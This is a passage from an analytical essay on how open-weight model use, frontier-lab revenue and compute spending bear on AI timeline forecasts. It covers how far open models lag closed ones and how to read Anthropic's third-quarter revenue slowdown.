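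The last case requires open-weight models to take about two-thirds of all AI spending by the end. That is consistent with Lambert's forecast of a large, scattered open market, but far above their share of present sales. The bias could also reverse if closed developers won back customers. If the missing share fell from 26% to 10%, threefold revenue growth would correspond to only about 2.5-fold growth in spending.

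### Thresholds that need no correction

Larsen's threshold applies to the leading AI company's annual revenue and lies between $100 billion and $10 trillion. A forecaster estimating when Anthropic will cross it should use Anthropic's revenue, regardless of how many people run Qwen on their own machines. Adding the missing use would compare a whole industry's sales with a threshold meant for one company.

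Larsen's reason for the upper limit already accounts for the rest of the industry. It assumes that when one company's revenue equals a tenth of world output, the AI industry's revenue equals half or more, so the other companies together earn at least four times as much as the leader. If the whole market is now between $220 billion and $250 billion, the others earn about twice as much as Anthropic.

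Open-weight models could still affect the choice of revenue threshold. If cheap competitors limit what the leading company can charge, it may reach AGI with lower revenue than Larsen supposed. Halving the threshold moves the date about 3.6 months earlier at tenfold annual growth and 7.6 months earlier at threefold. The forecaster would have to justify the lower threshold using prices and competition rather than a count of missing tokens.

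The AI Futures Project's revenue method also needs no correction, because it links the leading developer's revenue to that developer's own capability, and use that was missing from revenue throughout the period affects neither. If the missing share rose, the method would need correction, because future revenue would be lower at each level of capability than the past relationship implies.

Erdil's threshold is different because it is based on the wages paid for remote work, regardless of who supplies the AI that replaces the workers. Comparing it with frontier-lab revenue would require a correction for open-weight and self-hosted use. Erdil compares it with Nvidia's revenue, which already includes chips bought by inference providers and firms that self-host, so the correction should be smaller.

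### Revenue as evidence of usefulness and as a source of money

Developers' revenue is evidence of how useful AI is, and it also pays for the next models. Open-weight and self-hosted use missing from that revenue is further evidence of usefulness, but it doesn't pay for any training at OpenAI or Anthropic. When a hospital spends $3 million on chips and electricity to run an open-weight model, the money goes to the companies that sell them.

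Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). That was four times the $2.4 billion it spent running models for customers, and about 60% of its revenue.

Some timeline models use computing power directly and have no term for revenue or use. One is *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from METR, a research group that measures AI abilities. The model's two main inputs are researchers' labour and computing power, which grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Better software lets AI automate more research tasks, which speeds up further software improvements. In the median simulation, AI research reaches 99% automation in late 2032.

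Open-weight use can affect such a model only by changing how much computing power developers can afford. A forecaster who derives computing power from revenue should therefore use the revenue developers actually receive. If the forecaster adds $39 billion, the upper estimate of what open-weight users might pay at closed prices, the estimated budget is 30% larger than the real one. With the budget growing 2.6-fold a year, the forecast then reaches any given amount of computing power more than three months too early.

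Usefulness and investment can even shift a forecast in opposite directions. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on Claude, then moves all the work to an open-weight model at a tenth of the price. If the new model does the work equally well, AI is as useful to the company as before. But Anthropic loses $1 million a year in revenue, about $600,000 of which would have gone to research computing at the ratio for the first half of 2026. The forecaster should keep the same estimate of AI's usefulness but expect Anthropic's next models to arrive slightly later.

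Investors can delay that effect. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its stock listing. That would pay for more than seven years of research computing at the rate of the first half of 2026, though Anthropic plans to spend far more. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. Investors would probably lend or invest less if revenue stopped growing.

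Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from enterprises that pay for what they use, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little notice. As of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly two months of revenue at July's run rate. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

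### What open-weight use shows about capability

How much we can learn about the best AI from open-weight use depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the leading open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its capabilities index. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 in April, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.

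The four-month lag may be slightly too short. The best closed models have gained 14 points a year on the index since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, an eight-point gap equals almost seven months of progress. Mozilla reports that the gap on the same index had narrowed to five points by 1 September. That equals a little over four months at the same pace.

Mozilla separately used METR's measurements of task length to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert would take, and estimates the longest task a model can complete half the time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that was about 12 hours. The 4.4-month lag implies that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can at the same date, so the equivalent open model would manage about seven hours.

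In the same data, the task length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but newer tests of particular skills give little reason to expect that. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October analysis in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model at cybersecurity, was six to seven months behind. In a September test of furniture assembly from photographs, open-weight models trailed by about seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI safety institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity.

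| Date of estimate | Skill | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General index | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General index | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

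These tests measure different skills, so the longer lags in the autumn do not show that open models are falling behind. This kind of lag also does not measure how far ahead the newest closed model is. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but it scored 51 on the index used for the comparison, while Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60.

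Tokens from open-weight models are therefore mostly evidence that more people are using abilities closed models already had. Similarly, You and Bye divide revenue growth into progress, meaning better models, and diffusion, meaning wider use of existing ones. They expect that if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would keep growing for a while through diffusion.

Frontier-lab revenue reflects a lot of diffusion too. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic $100,000 or more rose from over 950 to over 11,900 in the year to September. This roughly 12.5-fold increase nearly matches the growth in quarterly revenue, so Anthropic may have grown mainly by adding large customers. But better models also lead existing customers to spend more, which moves some of them above $100,000, so the count does not cleanly separate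 diffusion from progress.

The spread of AI use matters more for forecasting when AI will transform the economy than for forecasting when the first AGI will arrive. Wide use of older abilities is part of the economic transformation, so leaving it out makes the change look further away. A hundredfold rise in open-weight tokens adds little evidence about when the first AGI will arrive beyond what the closed models' abilities already provide.

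Open-weight models have also begun to compete for the work that brings in most of Anthropic's revenue. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work in 2025, but they judge GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. This leaves a closed developer only a few months to charge a high price for a new ability before a cheap alternative appears. If open models catch up faster, frontier-lab revenue will understate how useful the newest models are.

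### How to read a slowdown in revenue

Slowing revenue is the hardest case for a forecaster to interpret. Demand may be saturating because customers already have as much AI as they want at its current ability. Or customers may be using more AI than ever but paying less for it because they have switched to open-weight models.

Total spending can mislead as badly as frontier-lab revenue does. Suppose customers buy 100 units of AI work from closed developers at $1 each. A year later they buy 60 units from closed developers at $1 and 80 units from open-weight providers at 10 cents. Closed developers' revenue has fallen by 40% and total spending by 32%, from $100 to $68, even though the amount of work has risen by 40%. Economists correct for this by valuing both years' output at the same prices. For AI, that would require judging whether an open-weight unit is as good as a closed one.

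Saturation would be evidence for a later date because it would mean that AI is less useful than its earlier growth suggested and that developers have less money for training. Switching to open-weight models would reduce only the developers' money for training.

It is hard to choose between these explanations, as Anthropic's third quarter shows. Its quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced that quarter's revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so lower prices explain very little of the slowdown.

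Switching to open-weight models probably doesn't explain most of it either. If Anthropic had grown by 144% again, it would have earned about $11 billion more in the quarter. If open-weight providers had done all that work at a tenth of the price, their annual revenue would have risen by about $4.5 billion. Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten probably earn between $4 billion and $6 billion a year from all their customers. Chinese developers and self-hosting could have taken on some of the work. But 144% a quarter is also an unreasonable standard, because it is equivalent to 35-fold growth a year.

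Mowshowitz offers other explanations: customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and use may dip in the summer. Any revenue Anthropic lost to OpenAI still counts in the two companies' combined total. OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. If that is growth over the second quarter, as it appears to be, the two companies grew at almost the same rate, and their combined revenue grew at a pace of nearly fivefold a year, slightly faster than in 2025.

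Growth in the combined total slowed more recently. OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI's forecast of $70 billion by the end of the year now looks out of reach. Anthropic added $10 billion in October, which raised the combined run rate from about $121 billion to $131 billion. At that pace, the total would grow about 2.6-fold in a year. If Anthropic adds $10 billion in each of the next two months and OpenAI stays flat, they will end 2026 at about $151 billion. That would still be five times their total at the start of the year, because growth was fast in the spring.

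One or two months of run rates are weak evidence, and Ehsan notes that holidays can distort Anthropic's figures. But the timing matches the change on OpenRouter, where spending has lagged behind token growth since early October.

Cutting waste is a third explanation for slower revenue growth. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) relays a consultant's story of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. If customers stop paying for output that nobody needed, revenue falls while useful work stays the same. In that case, the earlier revenue overstated how useful the models were, and the slowdown partly corrects the overstatement. In the same article, Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calls the risk of enterprises switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating".

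Several observations would help to tell saturation from switching:

| Observation | If demand is saturating | If users are switching to open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used across open and closed models | Growth slows | Growth continues |
| Open-weight providers' revenue | Growth slows | Rises by about 10 cents for each dollar closed developers lose |
| Closed developers' lost sales | Spread across most kinds of work | Concentrated in work that open-weight models do well |
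| Closed developers cut their prices | Use rises little | Some customers return |
| Rent for AI chips | Falls | Holds up |

If customers cut waste, it would look like saturation in most of these rows, so a forecaster would also need to ask them whether they are getting less done. The release of a stronger closed model would be a poor test, because it could both win back customers from open-weight models and create new demand.

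Evidence available in early December suggests that demand is not saturated. Weekly token use on OpenRouter grew by more than a third in two weeks of November, although a single cheap DeepSeek model accounted for much of the traffic. Baseten's revenue has tripled since June. Anthropic was still short of computing power in the third quarter. Nolan reports that it made an operating loss mainly because it bought capacity on expensive short-term contracts. A company with too few customers would have little reason to do that, unless it needed the capacity for research.

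Better evidence would come from inference providers' revenue for the fourth quarter, set beside OpenAI's and Anthropic's.
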